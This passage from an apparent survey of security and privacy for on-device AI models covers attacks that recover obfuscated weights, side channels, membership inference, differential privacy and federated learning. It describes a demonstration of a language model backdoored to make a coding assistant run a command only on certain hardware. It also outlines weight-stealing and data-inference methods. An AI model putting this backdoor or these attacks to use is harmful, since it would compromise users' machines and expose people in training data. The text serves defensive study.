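Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, broke this kind of disguise with an attack called ArrowMatch. In the example, the two numbers inside each neuron define an arrow. Rescaling changes the arrow's length and reordering changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. If the public base model has neurons (2.1, −0.9) and (−1.1, 3.9), the disguised neuron (1, −0.5) points within 4 degrees of the first and more than 130 degrees away from the second, so the attacker knows it came from the first. ArrowMatch pairs up all the neurons this way, adjusts their lengths to match the public model, and trains the result on a small number of the device's answers.

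The researchers tested five published schemes on language and image models and matched more than 98% of the neurons. The stolen copies were almost as good as if the weights had been unprotected. The attacker needs control of the device outside the TEE, the public base model, and labelled answers amounting to less than 1% of the original training data. An attacker could realistically have all three for a phone app built on a well-known model.

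In the same paper, the team proposed ArrowCloak, which also changes the directions. For each neuron's weights *w*ᵢ, the TEE releases

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

in shuffled order. The multipliers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ differ from neuron to neuron, but all the neurons share the secret vector *v*. Because of this sharing, the TEE needs only one extra product to correct a whole layer. On an Intel processor, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. ArrowMatch gained little against it. The team also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which cryptographers base some modern encryption.

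*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) presents an attack on a different shortcut. Some schemes hide the values that pass between the TEE and the accelerator by adding random noise and later subtracting its effect. Calculating the effect of fresh noise would take a full matrix multiplication, which the TEE is supposed to leave to the accelerator. To save time, the TEE can calculate the effects of a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in new random proportions for each input.

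A mixture of ten noise patterns always stays within the same ten-dimensional space, whatever the proportions, while the data has thousands of dimensions. An attacker who records enough traffic can map that space and separate the noise from the data. The researchers attacked a design based on the TransLinkGuard scheme and recovered the secret order of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about 6 minutes. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

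The same flaw defeats the checks in Soter and TSQP, two schemes that hide test inputs with known answers among the real ones to catch an accelerator that returns falsified results. The attacker can recognise the test inputs, answer them correctly and falsify the rest. This attack needs no public base model and works even if the TEE is perfect. Using fresh noise for every input would stop it but bring back the overhead that the shortcut avoided.

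Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Their paper, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, first showed that the argument for ArrowCloak's hardness is backwards. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as learning with errors is to solve requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The ArrowCloak paper only rewrote its scheme in the notation of learning with errors, which at best shows that anyone who could solve learning with errors could break ArrowCloak.

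A scheme with a faulty proof may still be secure, so the team also built an attack. Every neuron contains some multiple of the same vector *v*, so the attacker can estimate the direction of *v* by analysing all the disguised weights together. The attacker then removes this direction from both the disguised and the public weights, and matches the neurons much as ArrowMatch did. The attack recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order in all six models. Copies of three classifiers agreed with the originals on 94–99.5% of inputs. The attack took about 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small language model. The attacker needs the public base model but does not have to query the device.

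Using several secret vectors instead of one makes the copy worse, but also gives the TEE more to do. Liu and colleagues measured this on BERT-base with a task that has only two possible answers:

| Secret vectors | Copy agrees with original | TEE arithmetic, compared with running the protected layers inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
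| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The copy performs no better than random guessing only when the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator, which leaves no reason to use the disguise.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explained why so many schemes had failed. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes consist of only four operations: reordering, rescaling, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a few shared vectors. Any efficient combination of the four can be written as

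(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* contains the scattered changes, *L* the shared vectors, *D* the multipliers and Π the new order. None of the four mixes one neuron's weights with another's, so most of each neuron's direction survives.

Their attack, Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same weights. The device produces a new version each time it changes its secret keys, so changing the keys more often can help the attacker. Like ArrowMatch, Collapse needs the public base model and a small set of labelled answers. Its copies averaged 90–91% accuracy against five published disguises, including LoRO's and ArrowCloak's, and against the general formula. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91%, and one with only the public model and the same labelled answers reached 63%.

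The team then added two operations that blend neurons across both the rows and columns of the weight matrix. Collapse gained nothing on average against the new disguise, which ran about as fast as ArrowCloak. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, including less than 5 on the graphics processor. About 84% of the time was spent moving data and correcting results, and most of the rest was spent applying the disguise.

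Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also resisted the attack it was built to stop, but it was broken after about a year.

TZ-LLM avoids these attacks because its weights never leave the TEE. TEESlice releases no private weights for an attacker to match, but it must also hide the values it sends to the accelerator and should not reuse noise to do so. Mao and colleagues' Amulet disguises the whole model with random matrices, and they offer a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected model, and Zhou and colleagues did not test it. For now, a maker with a valuable model has better reason to trust a design that keeps the private weights inside the TEE than any of the low-overhead disguises.

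### Attackers with tools

All of these designs rely on the TEE, which can also fail. Two attacks, CLKSCREW on TrustZone and Plundervolt on Intel's SGX, abused processors' power-saving controls. If the clock runs too fast or the voltage drops too low, a circuit may not finish its calculation in time and may pass on a wrong value. Attackers can use such errors to extract keys or get past a security check. Both attacks worked from software, without physical access to the chip. Oesch and colleagues describe them as historical results on particular chips, but conclude that a maker should not claim resistance to physical attack without saying which attacks it tested.

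A TEE also does little to hide the power use and electromagnetic emissions that an attacker can use to work out weights. Masking protects the weights by splitting each secret value into random shares. For example, a chip that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0 could store the weight 37 as 200 and 93, which add up to 293, or 37 after wrapping around. Next time it would choose a different pair. To multiply the weight by 2, the chip doubles each share separately, so it never handles 37 or 74 directly. Each share looks random, so measuring only one reveals nothing about the weight.

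ReLU is harder to mask because whether a value is negative depends on both shares, but the protection must cover every step, including transfers to and from memory. Oesch and colleagues cite measurements by Dubey and colleagues in which masking neural-network circuits increased the product of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. For example, a circuit twice as large that takes 2.5 times as long has a factor of 5. Few battery-powered devices can accommodate that overhead for a whole model.

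Shuffling needs fewer resources. The chip performs a layer's operations in random order, so an attacker no longer knows which weight caused the signal at a given moment. If 100 multiplications are shuffled, a given weight is used at a given moment in only about one recording in 100. The attacker needs many more recordings but can still succeed. Researchers have also recovered the order from the signals the chip gives off while shuffling.

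The reordering and rescaling in the two-neuron example can serve the same purpose. A device could disguise its weights differently each time it starts, so that recordings from different days no longer match. But an attacker who holds the camera from the earlier example could still make 108,000 matching recordings in the first hour after a restart. Changing the disguise for every input would prevent this but would require more computing and memory. The method is also weaker than masking because it does not hide which neurons are active.

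Some chips have voltage and temperature sensors that detect tampering and erase the keys. An attacker could set these off to disable a device, which would be dangerous in a heart monitor.

### Tying a model to its device and proving ownership

Hardware binding makes a model work only on the device its maker prepared it for. In one scheme, HPNN, the model gives correct answers only with a secret key stored in the chip. Later researchers recovered information about the key from the locked weights and the model's answers, without reading it from the chip. Even perfect hardware binding would not stop someone from using the model on the original device, as DeMistify does with models inside apps.

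MMGuard ties a model to an app instead of a chip. According to Huang and colleagues, it rewrites the model so that the weights unpack correctly only with a key derived from the signatures of the app and its owner. It worked on 37 of 43 Android apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup time. But the checking code is in the app, where an attacker can study and change it.

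If a thief gets the model anyway, a watermark can help the owner prove where it came from. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, and the owner needs the suspect file to check for them. Others make the model give a secret, unusual answer to certain inputs, such as pictures with a small square in one corner, so the owner can check for them by using the suspect app. To find out which device leaked the model, the maker must give each device a different mark, but a thief with several copies may find the marks by comparing them.

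*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store watermark models that developers have already put into their apps. The tool extracts the model, changes some of its weights without retraining and puts it back. This worked for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%), even though some of the models were encrypted. The result also shows how easily someone else could alter those models.

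A watermark does not prevent anyone from using a stolen model. It helps only if the owner finds the copy and can act on it, so a competitor who uses the model privately faces little risk.

### Altered weights

An attacker who can extract a model from an app can often change it, put it back and distribute the app. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and puts the trigger on a real sign. The altered model handles all other signs correctly, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

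A signed manifest lets a device detect altered weights if it checks the manifest before loading the model. The manifest should cover the preprocessing code and settings as well as the weights, because a change in how the device scales an image can also change the answer. A signature alone does not stop an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw, since the maker signed that version too. To prevent this, the device can keep a minimum acceptable version number in protected storage and raise it with each update. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should hold a key that can sign releases for the others.

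These checks happen when the device loads the model, but a fault can change the weights in memory afterwards. Suppose an 8-bit weight has the value 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123. With a scale of 0.02, the real weight changes from 0.10 to −2.46. An attacker can cause such flips by disturbing the chip's voltage or, on some memory chips, by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. The file in storage is unchanged, so its signature is still valid. A device can periodically check the hash of the weights in memory, but this uses energy and misses any change that the attacker reverses between checks.

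The maker can also send test inputs with known correct answers, called canaries, and investigate any device that gets them wrong. Canaries test the model's behaviour, so they can reveal a problem even when the files look correct. They matter most when someone has put a backdoor into the official release, because the signature on that release is genuine. But no finite set of tests can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. A compromised device may also recognise the canaries and answer them correctly, as Saini and colleagues' attack did with the hidden test inputs in Soter.

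### Same weights, different behaviour

Even an unaltered weight file can behave differently on different devices. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, researchers typed the same greeting to the same language model on two machines. The model was connected to a coding assistant that had permission to run commands. When the model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, the assistant replied politely. When the model ran on a Mac, the assistant opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for whatever command an attacker might choose. The weight files had identical hashes, and nothing in the model's code checked which machine it was running on.

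The two machines behaved differently because the software on the Mac turned certain extremely small numbers into zero, while the software on the A100 kept them. This normally has no noticeable effect, but CertiK had trained the model to make the hidden behaviour depend on it. An auditor who tested the model only on the A100 would have seen the polite reply. Signatures, manifests and attestation would not have revealed the problem, because they confirm only that the device has the approved file.

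CertiK built this model for the demonstration, but the conditions are common on edge devices. Developers usually train and test on data-centre chips, then convert the model to lower precision (quantization) and run it on a phone or board with a different accelerator. Huang and colleagues' survey of attacks also includes backdoors that exploit quantization. Anyone checking a model for hidden behaviour therefore needs to test the converted version on the type of device customers will use, with the same runtime and accelerator settings.

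## Protecting the people in the training data

Encryption, signatures and trusted hardware protect a model's weights, but the model's ordinary answers can still reveal information about its training data. If the developers of the skin-check app trained it on photographs from a cancer clinic, someone who has a colleague's photograph could use membership inference to find out that the colleague was a patient there. A language model can reveal more, because it may memorise parts of its training text and repeat them word for word.

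Edge devices make both attacks easier, because nobody limits the attacker's queries. Having the weights as well seems to add little. In *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026), the best attack on one image classifier judged membership correctly 89.0% of the time with the weights and 87.1% with only the model's scores. Hiding some layers in a TEE, as DarkneTZ does, is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who can see detailed scores.

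### A test for membership

Training pushes a model towards the right answers on its training records, so it tends to be more confident about those records than about new ones. The simplest attack flags a record as training data if the model is very confident about it. This produces many mistakes, because a clear picture of a common mole is easy to classify whether or not it was in the training data.

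Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with a likelihood-ratio test:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many "shadow" models on random parts of it. Half of them train on the target record and half do not.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the confidence *p* in the record's correct answer and converts it to φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
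3. The attacker fits one curve to the models that had the record (mean μ_in, standard deviation σ_in) and another to those that did not (μ_out, σ_out).
4. The attacker queries the real model and compares how well the two curves explain its value:

Λ = *p*(φ | μ_in, σ_in) / *p*(φ | μ_out, σ_out)

5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

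Suppose the real model is 97% confident about the colleague's photograph, so φ is about 3.5. If φ averages 4 for shadow models trained with the photograph and 1 for those trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, then Λ is about 19, which is strong evidence that the photograph was in the training data. For an easier photograph, φ might average 3.5 in both groups. Λ would then be 1, and 97% confidence would not be evidence either way.

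Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in most of their tests. Training one on small photographs took six minutes, so a full set took about a day of computing.

### Why false positives matter

Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by their average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show the problem with this measure. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

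"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends measuring an attack's true-positive rate, the share of training records it finds, at a very low false-positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly flags. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the simple confidence attack had an average accuracy of 59.4% and the likelihood-ratio attack 63.8%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack found practically none of the training pictures and the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6% at the same false-positive rate.

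Even an attack with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people tested are in the training data. If a clinic trained a model on 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents, an attack run on every resident with these CIFAR-10 rates would correctly flag 84 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that earlier tests also exaggerated the danger by attacking models that fitted their training data too closely. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the attack identified 10.3% of the training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied copies of the pictures and randomly switching off neurons, cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on public pictures cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy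 on new pictures rose at the same time, from 93.6% to 97.0%.

A developer can check for this kind of overfitting without running an attack, by comparing the model's average error score (loss) on new pictures with its loss on training pictures. The loss on new pictures was 71 times as high for the first model and 1.4 times as high for the last. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, this ratio closely tracked the attack's success.

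These measures are not guaranteed to withstand better attacks. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) presents an attack that improved the true-positive rate by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

### What quantization changes

Rounding the weights to the precision most devices use removes few traces of individual records, even though it discards fine detail. Fu and colleagues tried eight attacks on six quantization methods. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, one attack was 87.1% accurate at full precision and 82–86% accurate for five of the six 4-bit versions. Using 8 bits made almost no difference.

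MobileNetV2 was an exception on one dataset. At 4 bits, most attacks on it scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, because rounding had made the model's confidence almost as low on its training pictures as on new ones. A developer therefore has to test the particular model.

At 2 bits most attacks failed, but many of the models also became too inaccurate to be useful. Two of the methods left the larger classifier only about 1% accurate, even on its training pictures. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, achieved a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy at even lower precision. When they limited each weight to three values, the share of CIFAR-100 training pictures that the likelihood-ratio attack identified fell from 37.7% to 0.3%, at an FPR of 0.1%. The model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%. However, they rounded only the weights, whereas Fu and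 colleagues also rounded the intermediate values, which is necessary on a chip that calculates only with integers.

Releasing two versions of a model can expose far more of its training data than releasing either one alone. Li, Gao and colleagues attacked an image classifier and its 8-bit version in *CompLeak*. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack on a single model identified 3.4% of the training pictures from the original and 3.2% from the 8-bit version. An attack that compared the scores from both identified 81.0%. Compression had changed the scores of training pictures more than those of new pictures, so the attack could use the change to tell them apart.

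The attacker needs similar data, the architecture and detailed scores from the full and compressed versions of the model. A company that offers the full model online and the compressed one on phones could give the attacker both sets of scores. The 8-bit version in this test was trained further to adapt it to rounding, so the result may be weaker when developers only round a finished model. Showing users a diagnosis without precise scores would block this attack, unless the attacker can read the scores from the phone's memory.

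### Text that a model can repeat

Researchers measure memorisation by giving a language model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) applied this test to passages that three small Pythia models were known to have memorised. Public records of the training data made this possible. Given 32 tokens of a passage, a model had to reproduce the next 32 exactly.

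| Model size | Exact continuations, full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Share that survived 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 75.6% | 73.4% | 29.4% | 39% |
| 410 million | 83.4% | 81.0% | 22.8% | 27% |
| 1 billion | 83.0% | 82.6% | 59.6% | 72% |

The 4-bit models lost memorised passages faster than they lost their general ability to predict text. The largest still repeated most of the passages and lost only about 4% of its general ability. Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of what they have memorised, but the middle-sized of the three models kept the least, so the evidence for this trend is weak.

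The method of rounding also affects how much training data a model leaks. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) planted invented business emails in the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Each email contained a random reference number, and they prompted the compressed model with the text that came before it. The model reproduced 5.3% of the numbers when compressed with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, and none when compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two other 4-bit methods.

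AWQ and GPTQ use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. AWQ protects the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the sample and pushes the rounding errors onto the rest. Kapelinski and Kreutz found signs that these errors fall on parts the model needs to predict rare tokens, such as those in an account number. This side effect helps protect privacy but is not guaranteed, and the attacker in their main test made only six attempts per record. However, the planted emails appeared between 3 and 100 times in the training data, and a model is less likely to memorise a record that appears once.

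Quantization can also bring back information that developers have tried to delete. Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular records, often by changing its weights very slightly. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.100 to 0.104, and the nearest values the quantized model can store are 0.10 and 0.12. Quantization rounds the weight back to 0.10, which undoes the change. Developers therefore need to test again for traces of the deleted data after compression.

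### Pruning and fine-tuning on the device

Pruning removes some of a model's capacity to memorise, but developers often retrain the smaller model on the original data to restore its accuracy. In *GECKO* (2020), an early study of embedded models, pruning alone made membership inference less accurate, but pruning followed by retraining made it more accurate than it was before pruning. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* also found that repeated pruning increased memorisation. Retraining does not always have this effect. When Li and colleagues removed 90% of a classifier's weights and retrained it, the best attack on the pruned version alone found 2.3% of the training pictures, down from 3.4%.

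Choosing which neurons to remove based on their effect on privacy may help. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) tested this on a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on text containing personal details. It measured membership inference by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random training record above a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before pruning, the stronger of two attacks had an AUC of 0.95. Removing between 0.8% and 3.2% of neurons at random lowered this to 0.87–0.93. Removing the same number of neurons that seemed to store personal details lowered it to 0.73–0.83, which still leaves a considerable risk.

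A phone can also adapt a language model to its user's own messages. LoRA, the most common method for this, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA led to far less word-for-word memorisation in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models than training all the weights. But membership inference still works on models adapted with LoRA, and the attacks in *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reached an AUC of 0.775 under cautious settings. The attacks improved when the attacker compared the adapted model with the publicly available original.

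*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on one person's small dataset makes the model more likely to memorise it, and that the adapter concentrates the private information in a small file. An adapter that stays on its owner's phone exposes little to outsiders, but an app that backs up or shares it should treat it as private data.

### A limit that holds for any attack

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one person, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure *M* satisfies it, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if

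Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit, such as one record, and for every set *S* of models that training might produce. With a small ε, training is almost as likely to produce any given model with a person's record as without it. The term δ allows for a small failure. It should be far below 1 divided by the number of records, because a procedure that simply publishes one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to that fraction.

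The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models that would make the attacker say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of landing in *S* is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ

At a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, an attacker can find at most 2.72 × 1% = 2.7% of the training records if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "not in the training data" gives a second limit, but for ε = 8 it is still 99.97%.

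| ε | Most training records an attack can find at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The same factor limits how much a model can increase an attacker's suspicion. If the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the colleague was a patient at the clinic, a model with ε = 1 can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is about 97%.

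The guarantee still holds whatever the developer later does to the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. Rounding or pruning the finished weights does not weaken it. But some quantization methods need sample text, and if the developer takes that text from the private data, the guarantee no longer covers the compressed model. Retraining a pruned model on the private data also breaks the guarantee, unless the retraining is private too.

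### Private training, step by step

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a modified form of gradient descent, called DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient *g* for each record, instead of one for the whole batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C*, by multiplying it by min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖). No record can now push the weights further than *C*.
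4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Update the privacy accountant, a calculation that tracks the total ε. The total grows with the number of steps and the share of records in each batch, and shrinks with more noise.

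If the limit *C* is 1 and two records have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), clipping shortens the first, which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second, which has length 0.5, unchanged. Their sum is then (0.9, 1.2). With σ = 0.7, the noise might be (−0.4, 0.5), which makes the sum (0.5, 1.7) and the average (0.25, 0.85), far from the noiseless average of (0.45, 0.6). In a batch of 1,000 records, noise of the same size would change the average by less than 0.001. Private training therefore works best with a lot of data and large batches, and poorly with the messages on a single phone.

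*Leaky Students* (2026) used these steps to train an adapter for a language model with 1.7 billion weights. It set *C* to 1 and aimed for ε = 8, which required noise multipliers of 0.60 for programming data and 0.698 for mathematics. It set δ to 1 divided by the number of records, which is too high for a strong guarantee.

Training a model privately takes extra work but does not slow the finished model, which needs no more forward passes or memory than the same model trained normally. For a model with a million weights, the gradient for a single record takes 4 MB in 32-bit numbers, about 12 times the memory of the STM32F746 microcontroller, so such training should run on a server or a phone.

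### What private training costs in accuracy

The first widely used results came from small networks. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It was 98.3% accurate without privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. A small network lost more accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, falling from 80% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a larger network and much larger batches, but ordinary networks trained without privacy reach more than 93%.

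These figures are for models trained only on the private data. Starting from a model trained on public data usually reduces the loss greatly, because the model then has less to learn from the private data.

Fu and colleagues also tested private training on the classifier from their quantization experiments. One attack was right 85.2% of the time against the unprotected model. With private training, this fell to 51.2% at ε = 5 and 50.3% at ε = 1. Quantizing the private model to 8 bits hardly changed the attack's success rate. Private training reduced the classifier's accuracy more than the other defences did, and they recommend dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, as a better compromise.

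However, they measured accuracy on the training pictures. Any defence that prevents memorisation lowers that figure, even if the model works just as well on new pictures, so a developer cannot learn from their comparison how much accuracy users would lose.

### One round of federated learning

Many companies want to learn from data on their customers' phones without collecting it. In federated learning, the phones do part of the training:

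1. A server chooses a group of available phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to phones with more data, and adds the result to the model.
5. The server starts another round with a different group.

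The messages or photographs stay on the phones, but the updates the phones send can reveal them. For a neuron that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant, the gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times some number *g*, and the gradient for the constant is *g* itself. If a phone trains on one three-pixel picture with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and *g* is −0.4, it sends −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36 for the weights and −0.4 for the constant. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first three numbers by the last to recover the exact picture.

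With several pictures, the gradients mix and simple division no longer works. The attacker can instead use gradient inversion, which starts with random pictures, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts them until that update matches the real one. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, cite several studies that recovered training images and text through gradient inversion. Larger batches and longer training on the phone make the search harder. Researchers have also tried sending the gradients at lower precision, according to *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026), but rounding alone sets no formal limit on what an attacker can recover.

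### What secure aggregation hides

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it calculate the sum without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and −1. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

| Phone | Update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
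| A | 5 | + 40 + 25 | 70 |
| B | 2 | − 40 + 10 | −28 |
| C | −1 | − 25 − 10 | −36 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. Real systems choose these numbers from a fixed range and wrap sums around at its end, which makes each message look completely random. The systems also need a way to remove the secret numbers of a phone that loses its connection halfway through.

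Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server but reveals the sum of the group's updates. If only one person in the group has typed an unusual name, the sum may still reveal that someone typed it. If the server controls all the other phones in the group, it can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining one. The finished model can also memorise training data, regardless of how the server collected the updates.

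Adding noise deals with these problems. Each phone clips its update to a maximum size. Then either the server adds noise to the sum of the updates, which people have to trust it to do, or each phone adds a small share of the noise before sending its update. This provides differential privacy for everything a phone contributes, not just for single records.

Hiding the individual updates also prevents the server from inspecting them for signs that someone is trying to corrupt the model, as Sen and Dasgupta note.

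### Google's keyboard and Apple's statistics

Google uses federated learning with differential privacy for Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu and colleagues at Google reported that all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a differential privacy guarantee. The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the server chooses phones completely at random, which it cannot do because phones take part only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Google instead uses DP-FTRL, which links the noise in different rounds so that some of it cancels out over time. Only two of the models were also trained with secure aggregation.

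Google states its guarantees with a different measure, ρ (rho), which ranged from 0.2 to 2 for these models. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ set to one in ten billion, this gives values of ε from about 4.5 to 15.6.

Apple gathers statistics, such as which emoji are popular, by adding noise to the data on each device before sending it. This method, called local differential privacy, does not require people to trust Apple's servers. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, the device sends the true answer with probability *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. It sends the true answer 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 98% of the time at ε = 4. Apple can still estimate the overall share of "yes" answers because it knows how often devices send the opposite answer.

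Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 4 for emoji and 2 for the types of health data that people record, with one contribution a day for each. In 2017 Tang and colleagues examined an early version of Apple's system on Mac computers and found that its settings allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day across four features.

The values are hard to compare because they protect different units:

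| System | ε | What one unit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard models | about 4.5–15.6 | everything one device contributes to training one model |
| Apple, emoji | 4 | one device's contribution on one day |
| Apple, types of health data | 2 | one device's contribution on one day |
| Private adapter in *Leaky Students* | 8 | one training record |

A person who contributes to Apple's emoji statistics every day for a week could, in the worst case, reach a total ε of 28. Someone with 1,000 messages in the adapter's training data would have far weaker protection than the ε for one record indicates. To judge how well a company protects people, readers need to know what its published ε applies to, such as a record or a person, and what period it covers.

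### The dispute over large values of epsilon

Most of these ε values are well above 1, and researchers disagree about how much privacy they provide. Jebreel and Sánchez consider a privacy budget meaningful only if ε is 1 or less. The table of limits supports their view, since an ε of 8 would not rule out an attack that identifies nearly everyone in the training data.

Defenders of larger ε values reply that no known attack comes close to these limits. The definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and sees the model after each noisy step, whereas someone with a shipped phone usually sees only the final version. The near-random results of Fu and colleagues at ε = 5 fit this view. The assumption is more realistic in federated learning, however, because every participating phone receives the current model and an attacker may own several phones.

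The failure of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fu and colleagues' figures for private training are averages, so an attack could still identify a few people with near certainty. In the same test, one setting of ordinary dropout also reduced the attack's accuracy to 51.2%, with no formal guarantee, so the attack's failure at ε = 5 does not show that the noise protected people. Jebreel and Sánchez likewise got strong resistance from good training practice alone, and their models became more accurate.

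Private training may still be worthwhile when an ε near 1 is impractical, because clipping limits the influence of unusual records, which are the easiest to memorise. But at ε = 8, almost all the evidence for privacy has to come from tests. These should run the strongest current attacks on the compressed model that customers will receive, together with any other version they can obtain, and measure the attacks' success at a low false-positive rate.

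## How adversarial inputs defeat compressed models

An attacker who cannot read or change a model may still fool it with an adversarial example. Tests show that rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits, which wipes out very small changes to the input, mostly just makes this weakness harder to find with certain attacks. An attacker with a surrogate model can still find it. Attacks on a camera in the street are less reliable than attacks that use a digital file, although one recent attack on commercial cars worked almost every time.

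### Searching for the worst small change

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*, and looks for the change δ that makes the model's loss *L* as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ *b* for every input value *i*

The budget *b* keeps the change too small for people to notice. Researchers usually write it as ε, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. A common choice for images is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. Some attacks instead limit the number of altered pixels or the total size of the change.

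Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, approaches a solution in steps:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

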